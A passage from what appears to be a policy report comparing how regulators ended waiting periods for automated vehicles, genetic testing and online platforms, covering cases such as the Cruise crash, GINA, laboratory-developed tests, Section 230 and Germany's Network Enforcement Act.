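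The order is hard to tie to one accident. It came five years after Brown's death and three after Herzberg's. A Tesla crash near Houston had killed two men and drawn heavy coverage two months earlier, and a new administration had taken office that January. The change of administration is probably the better explanation, because the regulator had the power to issue the order all along.

In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer operating in Texas, after reviewing video and reports the company had filed under the order. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's survey, notes that the crashes involved changing lanes, responding to other vehicles and responding to objects partly blocking the lane.

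### Cruise and California's permits

California regulated testing before anyone had died. It adopted its first rules in September 2014 and extended them to cars without a human inside in April 2018. A company needed one permit to test with an operator, another to test without one and a third to offer the cars to the public. The permits let the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) stop a company's driverless cars without first proving a defect, which NHTSA could not do.

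On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She suffered serious injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended before the dragging, and nobody mentioned it. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff knew of the dragging but did not point it out because they meant the video to show it, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video. The firm did not find that they had set out to deceive. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits,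 saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

The crash as Cruise first described it led to no suspension. Dragging a person under the car was a software failure that would probably have brought some restriction even if Cruise had disclosed it at once. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise had agreed. The open-ended suspension was much harsher, most likely because Cruise's incomplete account meant the DMV could no longer trust what the company told it about the next crash. But the DMV learned of the dragging and the incomplete account together, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

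The later penalties were all for how Cruise reported the crash, and no regulator fined it for the driving. California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's reports under the 2021 order left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

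The permits also produced evidence of doubtful quality. California required companies to report each year how often the software or the operator ended automated driving. The NTSB relayed a criticism that this requirement could reward unsafe behavior, because a developer can lower its count by letting the software keep driving in situations where a cautious system would hand over control.

### Tesla's recall and the Benavides verdict

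In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot after a series of Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. The investigation led to a recall in December 2023 of about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads. The agency argued that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed but sent out a software update with more warnings. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had examined 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It immediately opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

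This recall did not end the wait, since recalls rest on a general power over defective vehicles. It required one company to make one repair and placed no new duty on other makers of Level 2 systems. In March 2026 the NTSB, after investigating two more fatal crashes, recommended that NHTSA write safety rules for Level 2 systems. NHTSA had not responded by midyear. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that a member of Congress was still pressing the agency in September over misuse of Autopilot and Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving.

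The verdict in the most important lawsuit came after the recall. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

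The trial brought out evidence that regulators had not obtained. Tesla had maintained that it could not find key data from the crash, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it. The verdict also weakened a defense that had worked for years, that a driver who ignores the instructions bears all the blame. It changed how much a crash may cost Tesla, but it did not lead to a federal rule. The verdict cannot explain the recall, which came 20 months earlier.

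### Britain and China

Britain legislated without a disaster of its own. The government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart to review the law in March 2018, twelve days before the Tempe crash. The commissions held three consultations and reported in January 2022, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if the government authorizes it. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company is responsible for how the car drives, and the person in the seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offenses. The company commits a crime if it hides or falsifies safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies. The commissions had recommended these offenses well before the Cruise affair.

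Britain had no disaster of its own, but accidents still had some influence, since the commissions studied the Tempe crash. Expert advice and a wish to attract the industry mattered more. British law assumed a human driver, so developers needed a statute before they could run a commercial driverless service with confidence, and they had reason to support one. Parliament also avoided NHTSA's difficulty over consensus by defining the level of safety in words and leaving its measurement for later. As a result, the main duties will not bind anyone until further regulations are made, which the government plans for the second half of 2027.

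China's regulators acted after a fatal crash. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 with driver assistance engaged approached roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province at 116 kilometers per hour. The system warned the driver a couple of seconds before the car hit a concrete barrier, and three university students died. On April 16 the industry ministry called in about 60 representatives of carmakers and told them to stop advertising "autonomous" or "smart" driving, stop testing unfinished features on customers, and get approval before sending out certain software updates. In September it published a draft compulsory standard for driver assistance, intended to apply from 2027.

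The crash seems to have hastened tighter regulation more than caused it. A month earlier, the ministry and the market regulator had already issued a notice tightening control over software updates and recalls. The crash probably explains why regulators moved so quickly and suddenly focused on advertising, which had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

Regulators acted within weeks where they already had a power over the company concerned.

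| Starting point | Response | Time taken | Companies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash, March 2018 | Arizona suspended testing | 8 days | Uber |
| Xiaomi crash, March 2025 | Ministry restricted advertising and updates | 18 days | All carmakers |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | California suspended permits | 22 days | Cruise |
| NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, August 2021 | Recall | 28 months | Tesla |

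### The federal position in late 2026

NHTSA now plans to write its first standards for how automated cars drive. Jonathan Morrison, its head, described the plan in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency will first ask for comments on "behavioral competencies", the things an automated car must be able to do, and on tests to measure them. It hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, almost eleven years after the Tempe crash. The announcement followed failures by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, which had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses.

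Those incidents may have affected the timing, but the government has other reasons for the project. Its regulatory agenda lists the project as deregulatory, because a single federal method would spare developers from differing state laws. The agenda scheduled an advance notice for October 2026, a preliminary step the agency had already taken in December 2020. In September the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* still listed the first competency standards as an aim.

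Rules that ease requirements on developers have moved faster. In the first half of 2026 NHTSA proposed four changes for cars without manual controls, one of which would remove the requirement for a hand or foot brake. In October it proposed more equipment rules, including cyan lights. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, pointed out that only Tesla had a car with no steering wheel. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in September 2025 for permission to run its purpose-built cars commercially and received it by the end of July 2026. Techdirt reported that Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without seeking an exemption, and that NHTSA opened an investigation. The truck regulator had refused to exempt Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, from rules on warning lights. Aurora sued, dropped the suit in October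 2025 and received a waiver three months later. The same pattern appeared with drones, where companies barred from operating pushed hardest for the wait to end.

In the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposed a voluntary scheme of federal oversight. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2026, noting that industry commenters predicted few companies would join and that safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme too weak.

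The bills in Congress would go further:

- The SELF DRIVE Act would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles and let developers remove manual controls.
- The BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill, would set federal safety requirements for automated trucks and let the truck regulator override some state rules. A House committee approved it in May 2026. In July its chairman expected no floor vote until after the August recess, Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported, although the existing highway law was due to expire on September 30.
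- A bill introduced in July by Representative Kevin Mullin would set national standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). San Francisco, which had years of trouble with stalled robotaxis, supported it.

A United Nations working party approved a global technical regulation for automated driving in June 2026, with American support. The regulation has no force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through a rulemaking.

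The only federal duty that came out of the first decade of deaths, crash reporting, rests on an administrative order that a later administration could narrow again or let lapse. NHTSA once planned to make the order a permanent rule. In its May 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA instead asked for a three-year reinstatement of the paperwork approval that federal agencies need to collect information. Federal law protects people from penalties for ignoring a collection that lacks a current approval. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit product tester, backed mandatory reporting in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

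### Insurers and experts

Insurers did not withdraw. Motor insurance is compulsory for nearly all American drivers, and the existing system covered the crashes. The best-known evidence from insurers, a study of Waymo's liability claims, found lower claim rates than for human drivers.

Experts had not agreed on how to evaluate robotaxis either, and NHTSA used this as a reason to keep waiting. Researchers did agree on a narrower point, that people monitor an automated system poorly when it rarely fails. The NTSB called this automation complacency and found that it led to the operator's distraction in the Tempe crash. That finding could have supported a federal rule on driver monitoring long before experts agreed on how to evaluate robotaxis. NHTSA acted on it in the 2023 Tesla recall but has not issued a rule covering other manufacturers.

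## Genetic testing: expert advice, court cases and a law passed ahead of the harm

A genetic test hurts people mainly through how the result is used. An employer may turn down an applicant, an insurer may raise a premium, or a patient may have an operation she does not need. The United States handled these dangers separately, and the waits ended differently. Congress spent more than twelve years on a bill against genetic discrimination and passed it in 2008, when there were few known victims. The FDA let companies sell health tests directly to consumers for about six years, stopped the best-known seller in 2013, and began authorizing such tests in 2015. The agency has never regulated most of the tests that laboratories develop for their own use, although government advisers have urged more oversight since the 1990s.

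### The law against genetic discrimination

Louise Slaughter, a microbiologist and member of Congress from New York, introduced the first version of the bill in December 1995, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*. The next year a company began selling a test for BRCA mutations, which greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.

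Part of the wait ended quickly, when a 1996 law stopped employers' health plans from treating a genetic predisposition as an existing illness. Most states also passed their own laws. Slaughter's bill was meant to fill the remaining gaps in federal law, mainly in individually bought health insurance and in hiring and firing.

Two court cases supplied much of the hard evidence. Employees of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a federal research center in California, sued after learning that it had secretly tested blood and urine from their medical examinations. The laboratory had tested for syphilis and pregnancy, and had tested Black employees' samples for sickle cell trait. In *Norman-Bloodsaw v. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory* (1998), a federal appeals court let them sue for invasion of privacy and for race and sex discrimination, but rejected their claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act.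 In 2001 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, sued the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway. The company had secretly tested the blood of workers with carpal tunnel syndrome, a wrist injury, for a rare mutation that might have let it blame the injury on their genes. The tests came to light because one worker's wife, a nurse, wondered why a wrist examination required so much blood. The railway settled in 2002 for $2.2 million.

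Neither case involved a worker who lost a job because of a test result, and existing law gave the workers a remedy in both. Opponents used this to argue against the bill. Lawrence Lorber of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told American Medical News (2005) that the bill looked like "a law in search of a problem". The article described the $2.2 million settlement as one of the few documented cases.

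There was even less evidence against health insurers. In a study published in 2000, Mark Hall and Stephen Rich compared states with and without laws against genetic discrimination. They found almost no well-documented cases of insurers asking for or using predictive test results, and the laws seemed to make little difference. This makes it less likely that cases were rare because state laws were already preventing discrimination. It is more plausible that some cases went undetected, since rejected applicants rarely learn the reason and the railway's workers found out about the testing by luck.

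Roberts (2010), in *Preempting Discrimination*, calls the resulting Act the first preemptive antidiscrimination statute in American history, because Congress's earlier laws targeted discrimination that was already established. The Act's findings, reprinted on the reference site CustomsMobile, do cite some history, including the Berkeley case and state laws from the early 1970s that required African Americans to be screened for sickle cell anemia.

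Supporters had a better argument, which was that fear of discrimination was itself causing harm. People were avoiding tests that could help them, and researchers were losing volunteers. Slaughter recalled, in a transcript from the National Human Genome Research Institute (2019), that doctors were telling women "Until this genetic bill gets passed, don't get tested." In studies at the National Institutes of Health, about a third of the people offered a test for breast cancer risk declined it and cited worries about privacy and health insurance. A woman who skips the test may miss the screening that would have caught her cancer, even if no insurer has discriminated against anyone.

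A law can keep people from avoiding genetic tests out of fear only if they know about it and trust it. Surveys after 2008 found that most Americans had never heard of the Act, so it probably reassured fewer patients than its supporters expected. The fear was still a real warning sign, but regulators rarely look for such signs because deciding against a test doesn't generate an incident report.

The evidence changed little between 2002 and 2008. As with the crash-reporting order for automated cars, a change in who held power explains the bill's timing better than any event does. While the bill was still pending, Slaughter complained that the House had taken six years to hold its first hearing. The Senate passed the bill 98 to 0 in 2005 and 95 to 0 in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The House, under Republican leaders who listened to employers' objections, let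 the 2005 version die. Democrats took control in January 2007 and passed the bill that April. One senator then held it up for most of a year over employers' exposure to lawsuits. Ron Paul cast the only House vote against the final version, as Scientific American's *Congress Passes Bill Barring Genetic Discrimination* reported. President Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) on May 21, 2008.

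Enforcement of the Act has not revealed widespread genetic discrimination. By December 2013, according to *Genetic Discrimination*, people had filed just over 1,000 charges under its employment rules, well under one percent of the charges the EEOC received in those years. The EEOC's early lawsuits concerned employers who asked about family medical history, which the Act also covers. The first case to reach a jury, in 2015, involved a Georgia warehouse company that had tested two workers' DNA to find out who was leaving feces on the floor. Neither man was responsible, and the jury awarded them more than $2 million, which the judge later reduced to $600,000.

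### Life insurance in Britain, Canada and Australia

GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and life insurers in most American states may still use genetic results. Florida banned the practice in 2020. In the other English-speaking countries, where public systems pay for most medical care, the debate was mainly about life insurance.

Insurers want to see test results because of adverse selection, the tendency of people who know they are at high risk to buy more insurance. In an invented group of 1,000 people who each buy $100,000 of life cover for a year, ten carry a mutation that gives them a 1 in 100 chance of dying that year, and the others have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Expected claims are $109,000, so the insurer must charge each person at least $109. Suppose the ten learn their risk from a test that the insurer cannot see, and buy five times as much cover. Expected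 claims rise to $149,000, and the price of $100,000 of cover rises to $143 for everybody. If the ten buy the same amount as before, the price does not change. The strength of the insurers' argument therefore depends on how many people get bad results and how much more cover they buy.

In Britain, a government committee in 2000 approved insurers' use of genetic test results for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder caused by a single gene. After criticism from members of Parliament, the industry agreed in 2001 to a moratorium on using genetic test results. The industry and the government have renewed the agreement ever since, and it is now a code of practice. Insurers may ask for a predictive result only for Huntington's, and only for life policies above £500,000. Parliament has never made the agreement binding, so by the strict test Britain's wait-and-see period has not ended after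 25 years. Insurers have a reason to comply, because breaking the agreement would make a law more likely.

Canada passed its Genetic Non-Discrimination Act in 2017. The act prohibits requiring a person to take a genetic test, or disclose the results of one, as a condition of a contract, and the maximum penalty is C$1 million and five years in prison. A senator introduced the bill, and the House of Commons passed it although the cabinet opposed it as unconstitutional. Canada's actuaries had predicted that a ban would raise insurers' death claims by a third or more, assuming that most people with a bad result would buy large policies. Insurers offered instead to voluntarily ignore results for policies up to C$250,000. Parliament passed the law anyway, and the Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four in 2020.

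Australia tried a voluntary approach, then abandoned it. Before 2019, people with a high-risk genetic variant could face higher insurance premiums, exclusions or refusal, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Australia's genetic discrimination ban*. A parliamentary committee recommended in 2018 that such discrimination be banned. The industry adopted its own moratorium the next year, covering life insurance policies up to A$500,000. Researchers at Monash University monitored the moratorium and concluded that it did not protect people adequately. The Australian Medical Association argued that voluntary moratoriums confuse people and deter them from testing.

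The Australian government announced a ban in 2024, and Parliament passed it on April 1, 2026. Under the new law, an insurer that asks for or uses protected genetic information in underwriting commits a strict liability offense, so prosecutors need not prove intent (Regulation Tomorrow, *Protecting genetic information is no joke*, 2026). The ban took effect on October 8, with penalties of up to A$1.65 million (Cueto, *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, 2026). Insurers may still consider symptoms, diagnosed diseases and family history. They may also use a genetic result that a customer volunteers in writing, as long as it does not make the offer worse (Australian Treasury, *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results*, 2026). The law requires a review every five years.

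| Country | Form of protection | Predictive results that life insurers may use |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Voluntary agreement since 2001 | Huntington's disease, for cover above £500,000 |
| Canada | Criminal law since 2017 | Results the customer volunteers in writing |
| Australia | Industry moratorium from 2019, law since October 2026 | Results the customer volunteers in writing, if they do not worsen the offer |

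In Australia the signal was an evaluation of the voluntary code, together with years of lobbying by doctors, researchers and patients' groups. Insurers in all three countries kept offering cover but wanted access to test results so that they could price the risk. They worried that customers would know more about their own risk than insurers did. This worry is not evidence that genetic tests are dangerous.

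### Tests sold directly to consumers

In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, bought genetic tests from four websites that promised personalized diet advice. Its investigators invented 14 customers but used DNA from two people, a baby girl and a middle-aged man. The advice mostly followed the lifestyle answers on the order form. For example, customers who said they smoked were advised to stop. Some sellers also recommended personalized supplements for about $1,200 a year, when similar vitamins cost about $35. Federal agencies responded with a leaflet urging consumers to be skeptical.

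A wave of better-funded companies followed, including 23andMe, which began selling a broad health and ancestry test in late 2007. Federal advisers reported "significant gaps" in the evidence that genetic tests were useful, especially those sold directly to consumers, according to a 2008 presentation from the National Human Genome Research Institute. The FDA did not act until May 2010, when Pathway Genomics, a small San Diego company, announced that about 6,000 Walgreens drugstores would sell its saliva kit. Within days, the FDA wrote to Pathway that the kit appeared to need its clearance, and Walgreens dropped the plan. In June the FDA sent similar letters to five more companies, including 23andMe, and it wrote to others in July.

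The GAO published its second investigation on July 22, 2010. Its staff had sent four companies two samples from each of five people, one with the donor's true details and one with invented ones. Different companies told the same man that his risk of prostate cancer was below average, average and above average. A donor with a pacemaker for an irregular heartbeat was told that he had a reduced risk of that condition. Most of the FDA's letters came before these findings were published, so the findings cannot have caused them. The Walgreens announcement is the more likely cause. It involved no injury and no new scientific finding, only the prospect of a very large increase in exposure, much like the forecast of Christmas drone sales that hurried the FAA in 2015.

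The letters did not end the wait. 23andMe applied for clearance of some of its tests in 2012, then stopped replying to the FDA in May 2013 and launched a television campaign that summer. By then it had cut its price to $99 and had roughly half a million customers. On November 22, 2013, the FDA sent a warning letter ordering it to stop marketing the service. The agency worried that a woman with a false positive for BRCA might have her breasts or ovaries removed needlessly, and that customers might change the doses of their medicines without seeing a doctor. It named no patient who had done either. A customer filed a class action five days after the letter, so in this case the regulator prompted the lawsuit.

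The best study of such customers suggested that the FDA was too worried. Cinnamon Bloss and colleagues followed about 2,000 people who had bought a similar test, and reported in 2011 that on average the results had no measurable short-term effect on anxiety, diet, exercise or use of screening tests. But the test did not include BRCA, and people who choose to join a study may be calmer than the general public, so the finding is weak evidence of how a rare customer would react to an alarming false result.

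Binding rules specific to these tests came in February 2015, when the FDA authorized 23andMe's test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. Such an authorization also creates a product category and sets requirements for later products in it, including evidence that the test is accurate and that ordinary customers understand the report. The FDA did the same in 2017 for tests of a person's own disease risk, covering ten conditions including Parkinson's disease, and in 2018 it authorized a test for three BRCA mutations. 23andMe had wanted clearance since 2012, and it benefited from rules built around its own product.

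The authorizations cover only the reports. Customers could still download their raw genetic data and run it through other websites. In 2018 Ambry Genetics, a clinical laboratory, rechecked genetic variants that 49 patients had found this way, and 40 percent of the variants were false positives.

### Laboratory-developed tests

A company needs the FDA's permission to sell hospitals all but the simplest test kits, but a laboratory that designs its own test and runs it on samples sent to it has generally needed none. The FDA has claimed authority over both since the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, but it used enforcement discretion for most laboratory-developed tests. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024) explains that in 1976 laboratories mostly made these tests in small numbers for local patients, often for rare diseases. The agency never formally decided to exempt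 them, and it says the policy "developed as a matter of practice".

Laboratories did have another regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programs and certifies laboratories under a 1988 law known as CLIA. CMS checks staff qualifications and quality control, but not clinical validity, meaning whether a test result corresponds to a disease or a higher risk of one. In 2008 the Genetics and Public Policy Center, a research group in Washington, counted hundreds of genetic tests in clinical use, of which the FDA had reviewed about a dozen.

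Government advisers kept pointing to this gap:

- In 1997 a task force commissioned by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy wrote that laboratories should offer no genetic test whose clinical validity was unproven, as Public Citizen, a consumer group, recounts.
- A committee advising the health secretary held public consultations in 2000 on SACGT's *Adequacy of Oversight of Genetic Tests* (2000). It then recommended that the FDA oversee all new genetic tests. The Genetics and Public Policy Center noted in 2008 that nobody had acted on this.
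- Its successor repeated the advice in SACGHS's *U.S. System of Oversight of Genetic Testing* (2008) and extended it to all laboratory tests, because it could find no principled difference between genetic tests and other complex ones. It also asked for a compulsory public registry of tests. The National Institutes of Health opened a voluntary one in 2012.

Appointed advisers had long agreed on this, but the people who ran the laboratories did not. The main laboratory trade association and the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, strenuously opposed FDA control. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), a notice from the association for blood banks, also opposed it, citing costs and the risk of stifling innovation. Opponents argued that laboratories must be able to adjust tests quickly and were already covered by CLIA.

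The FDA drafted guidance for one group of complex tests in 2006 and for laboratory-developed tests generally in 2014, but finished neither. Even a scandal did not lead it to complete the second draft. From October 2015, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos, a celebrated blood-testing company, was giving patients unreliable results from tests it had developed itself. The company voided two years of results from its own machines, and in 2016 CMS revoked its laboratory's certificate. A few months later, shortly after the presidential election, the FDA shelved its 2014 draft. A new rule may have looked less urgent because CMS already had the power to punish Theranos.

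Inaction also kept the evidence weak. Laboratories did not have to report faulty results to the FDA or list their tests, so in 2024 the agency still had no reliable inventory of what was on the market. It learned from several kit manufacturers, which did have to report errors, that high doses of biotin, a common vitamin supplement, were distorting some blood tests. Those manufacturers redesigned their tests, but the FDA could not tell which laboratories' tests had the same fault. During the Covid pandemic, laboratories needed emergency authorization for their tests, which gave the agency an unusual chance to examine them. Agency officials later wrote that 82 of the first 125 applications from laboratories had problems with design or validation. Critics were unconvinced by the FDA's cases of harm. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that some involved tests that laboratories had submitted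 to the agency, which had rejected them or had them revised, so these cases showed that the existing system worked.

Congress considered the VALID Act, which would have created a new category for all such tests under the FDA, but left it out of a major funding law in 2022. The FDA then acted on its own (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Its final rule of May 6, 2024 would have phased in device requirements over four years and exempted tests already on the market from many of them. The agency estimated the benefits at $3.5 billion a year and the costs at $1.3 billion, with wide, overlapping ranges.

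Laboratory groups sued, and on March 31, 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, in a federal court in Texas, threw out the entire rule. He held that the statute gave the FDA no authority to regulate these tests as devices. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) notes that he relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires courts to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. The first requirements were due to take effect in May 2025, so no laboratory ever had to comply with the rule. By the strict test, the wait that began in 1976 has not ended.

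The FDA probably lost its case because it waited. If it had written the rule soon after the 1997 report, courts would still have usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Laboratory testing was also a smaller business then. By 2023, when the FDA proposed its rule, testing was a multibillion-dollar national industry, according to Fortune (2023), and could afford to fight. The advisers had been right that the gap mattered, but they were experts on testing and could not settle whether a 1976 statute covered laboratories.

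The FDA did not appeal. In September 2025 it restored the old wording through *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), which had to include an economic analysis of the change. The agency adjusted its earlier figures for inflation and reversed them, estimating that the country would forgo $3.7 billion a year in benefits and save $1.4 billion in costs.

Some oversight remains. The FDA still regulates test kits, components and certain software, and New York State reviews many laboratory-developed tests before laboratories may use them (Arnold & Porter, *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA*, 2026). In May 2026 Representative Neal Dunn introduced the first bill on these tests since the ruling, according to Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act* (2026). It would declare that the tests are not medical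 devices and have CMS oversee their validity under an expanded CLIA. CMS also prepared a request for public comments on its CLIA rules, and the White House finished reviewing the request in July. In June the bill had no cosponsors and no Senate companion, and Dunn was due to retire at the end of the year, according to the specialist blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

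## Online platforms: lawsuits, leaked documents and failed voluntary codes

The FDA lost its case on laboratory tests because a court held that a 1976 statute did not cover them. Congress was clearer about online platforms. A 1996 law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and Congress has since made only narrow exceptions. Britain, Australia and the European Union never gave platforms such strong protection, and all three now have broad platform laws. Their reasons differed and included a mass shooting, a teenager's death and a voluntary code that failed a test.

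### Section 230

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused a brokerage called Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Stratton sued Prodigy for libel. The question was whether Prodigy resembled a newspaper, which answers for the letters it prints, or a bookshop, which usually doesn't answer for books it had no reason to suspect. A federal court had treated CompuServe, a rival service, as a bookshop in 1991 because it did not review what appeared on its forums. In May 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it had content guidelines and used software to screen out offensive words. A company that tried to clean up its message boards therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that did nothing. (The accusation was sound, and Stratton's founders later pleaded guilty to fraud.)

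Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote a provision to remove that penalty, and it became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in February 1996. It bars anyone from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides, and it lets a service remove material in good faith without becoming liable. The Act also declared a policy of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Congress deliberately chose not to regulate the technology and set no date for revisiting that choice.

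Courts soon interpreted Section 230's protection broadly. Days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone on America Online advertised T-shirts mocking the victims and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ads. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked the company to remove the posts. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his lawsuit even though the company knew about the posts. The judges reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

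For two decades, American judges usually dismissed lawsuits over harm on online platforms before the stage at which each side has to hand over documents. The dismissed suits produced no damages for victims, and the public had little chance to learn through the courts what platforms knew about the harm on their sites.

### Backpage and the exception of 2018

Backpage was a classified advertising site that carried many ads for prostitution, some of them for trafficked children. Three women sued it, saying traffickers had sold them through the site when they were minors. In March 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston ruled against them. The court accepted, for the sake of argument, that Backpage had designed its site to make trafficking easier, but held that Section 230 still protected it and that any remedy had to come from Congress.

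A Senate subcommittee was already investigating, and it could demand documents that the women never got. When Backpage's chief executive refused to comply with its subpoena, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce it in court. The subcommittee obtained more than a million pages and reported in January 2017 that Backpage had used a filter to delete words such as "lolita" and "amber alert" from advertisements before publishing them. Backpage closed its adult section within hours of the report.

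Congress passed an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking by 388 votes to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate, and President Trump signed it in April 2018. Victims can now sue a site that knowingly assists trafficking, and states can prosecute the site. The main trade association of internet companies had opposed the bill until senators narrowed the wording in November 2017. The failed lawsuits and the investigation were probably both necessary, because the Boston ruling proved that the law had a gap and the subpoena produced the facts that made the gap intolerable.

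The new law did less than its supporters had hoped. The FBI seized Backpage under existing criminal laws five days before the president signed the Act. According to the Government Accountability Office, prosecutors had brought only one case under the Act's new federal crime by 2021.

### Germany's removal test

Germany came closer to a working trigger than any other country in the four cases. Hate speech on social networks surged in 2015 as refugees arrived in large numbers. Much of it was already illegal, since German criminal law bans incitement to hatred, Holocaust denial and Nazi symbols. Heiko Maas, the justice minister, set up a task force with Facebook, Google and Twitter, and in December 2015 the companies made a non-binding promise to review most reported posts within 24 hours.

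Two ministries then paid a youth-protection organization to check. Its researchers found posts that clearly broke the criminal law, reported them as ordinary users, and checked whether they were still up after 24 hours, 48 hours and a week. If a post on YouTube or Twitter survived a week, they reported it again from an accredited account. Finally, they wrote to the companies directly. The first full test covered 622 posts in the summer of 2016, and the researchers repeated it in January and February 2017.

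| Company | Removed after an ordinary user's report, summer 2016 | Same measure, early 2017 | Removed within 24 hours, early 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 46% | 39% | 31% |
| YouTube | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| Twitter | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Between the two rounds, Maas warned the companies that the checks would run until March and that they faced legal measures if removal rates stayed low, as *Germany: Clock ticking for Facebook to act over hate speech* (2016) reported that November. The same report noted that in the summer Facebook had removed 91 percent of the posts, and Twitter 82 percent, once the researchers used privileged accounts or contacted the companies directly. So the companies could recognize illegal posts but were ignoring ordinary users who reported them.

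On March 14, 2017, Maas published the new results and a draft law together. The bill reached parliament on May 16. *Fighting Hate Speech and Terrorist Propaganda on Social Media in Germany*, the source of the 24-hour rates, notes heavy criticism of how little time members had to debate it and points to the approaching federal election as a reason. Parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act on June 30. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the Act took full effect in January 2018, with fines of up to €50 million for companies that systematically fail to handle complaints. Large networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week.

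Germany therefore had a measurement, a date and an announced consequence, but no threshold, because Maas never said what rate would be good enough. YouTube went from 10 percent to 90 and came under the same law as Twitter, which had done nothing. If Maas had promised in advance to exempt any company above, say, 70 percent, Facebook would have had a stronger reason to copy YouTube. Maas had the draft law ready on the day he published the results, so the second test probably influenced the law's timing and the argument for it more than the decision to legislate.

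The test was better evidence than the drone sightings or the crash reports, mainly because researchers knew how many illegal posts they had reported and could calculate a removal rate. But they reported only about 200 posts per company, so chance could easily explain Facebook's fall from 46 to 39 percent, though not the gap between YouTube and Twitter. The company disputed its figures and cited a test by a self-regulation body for online media, which found that Facebook removed more than 65 percent of illegal content within a day. Because test results can differ this much, a trigger that depends on one number needs a rule about who measures it.

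The European Commission ran similar checks on a voluntary code it had agreed with the companies in May 2016. Removal rates rose from 28 percent that December to 70 percent in January 2018, and the Commission held off on a hate speech law. This may show that a code works when someone publishes the results. But by then the companies also faced possible fines in Germany, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was voluntary.

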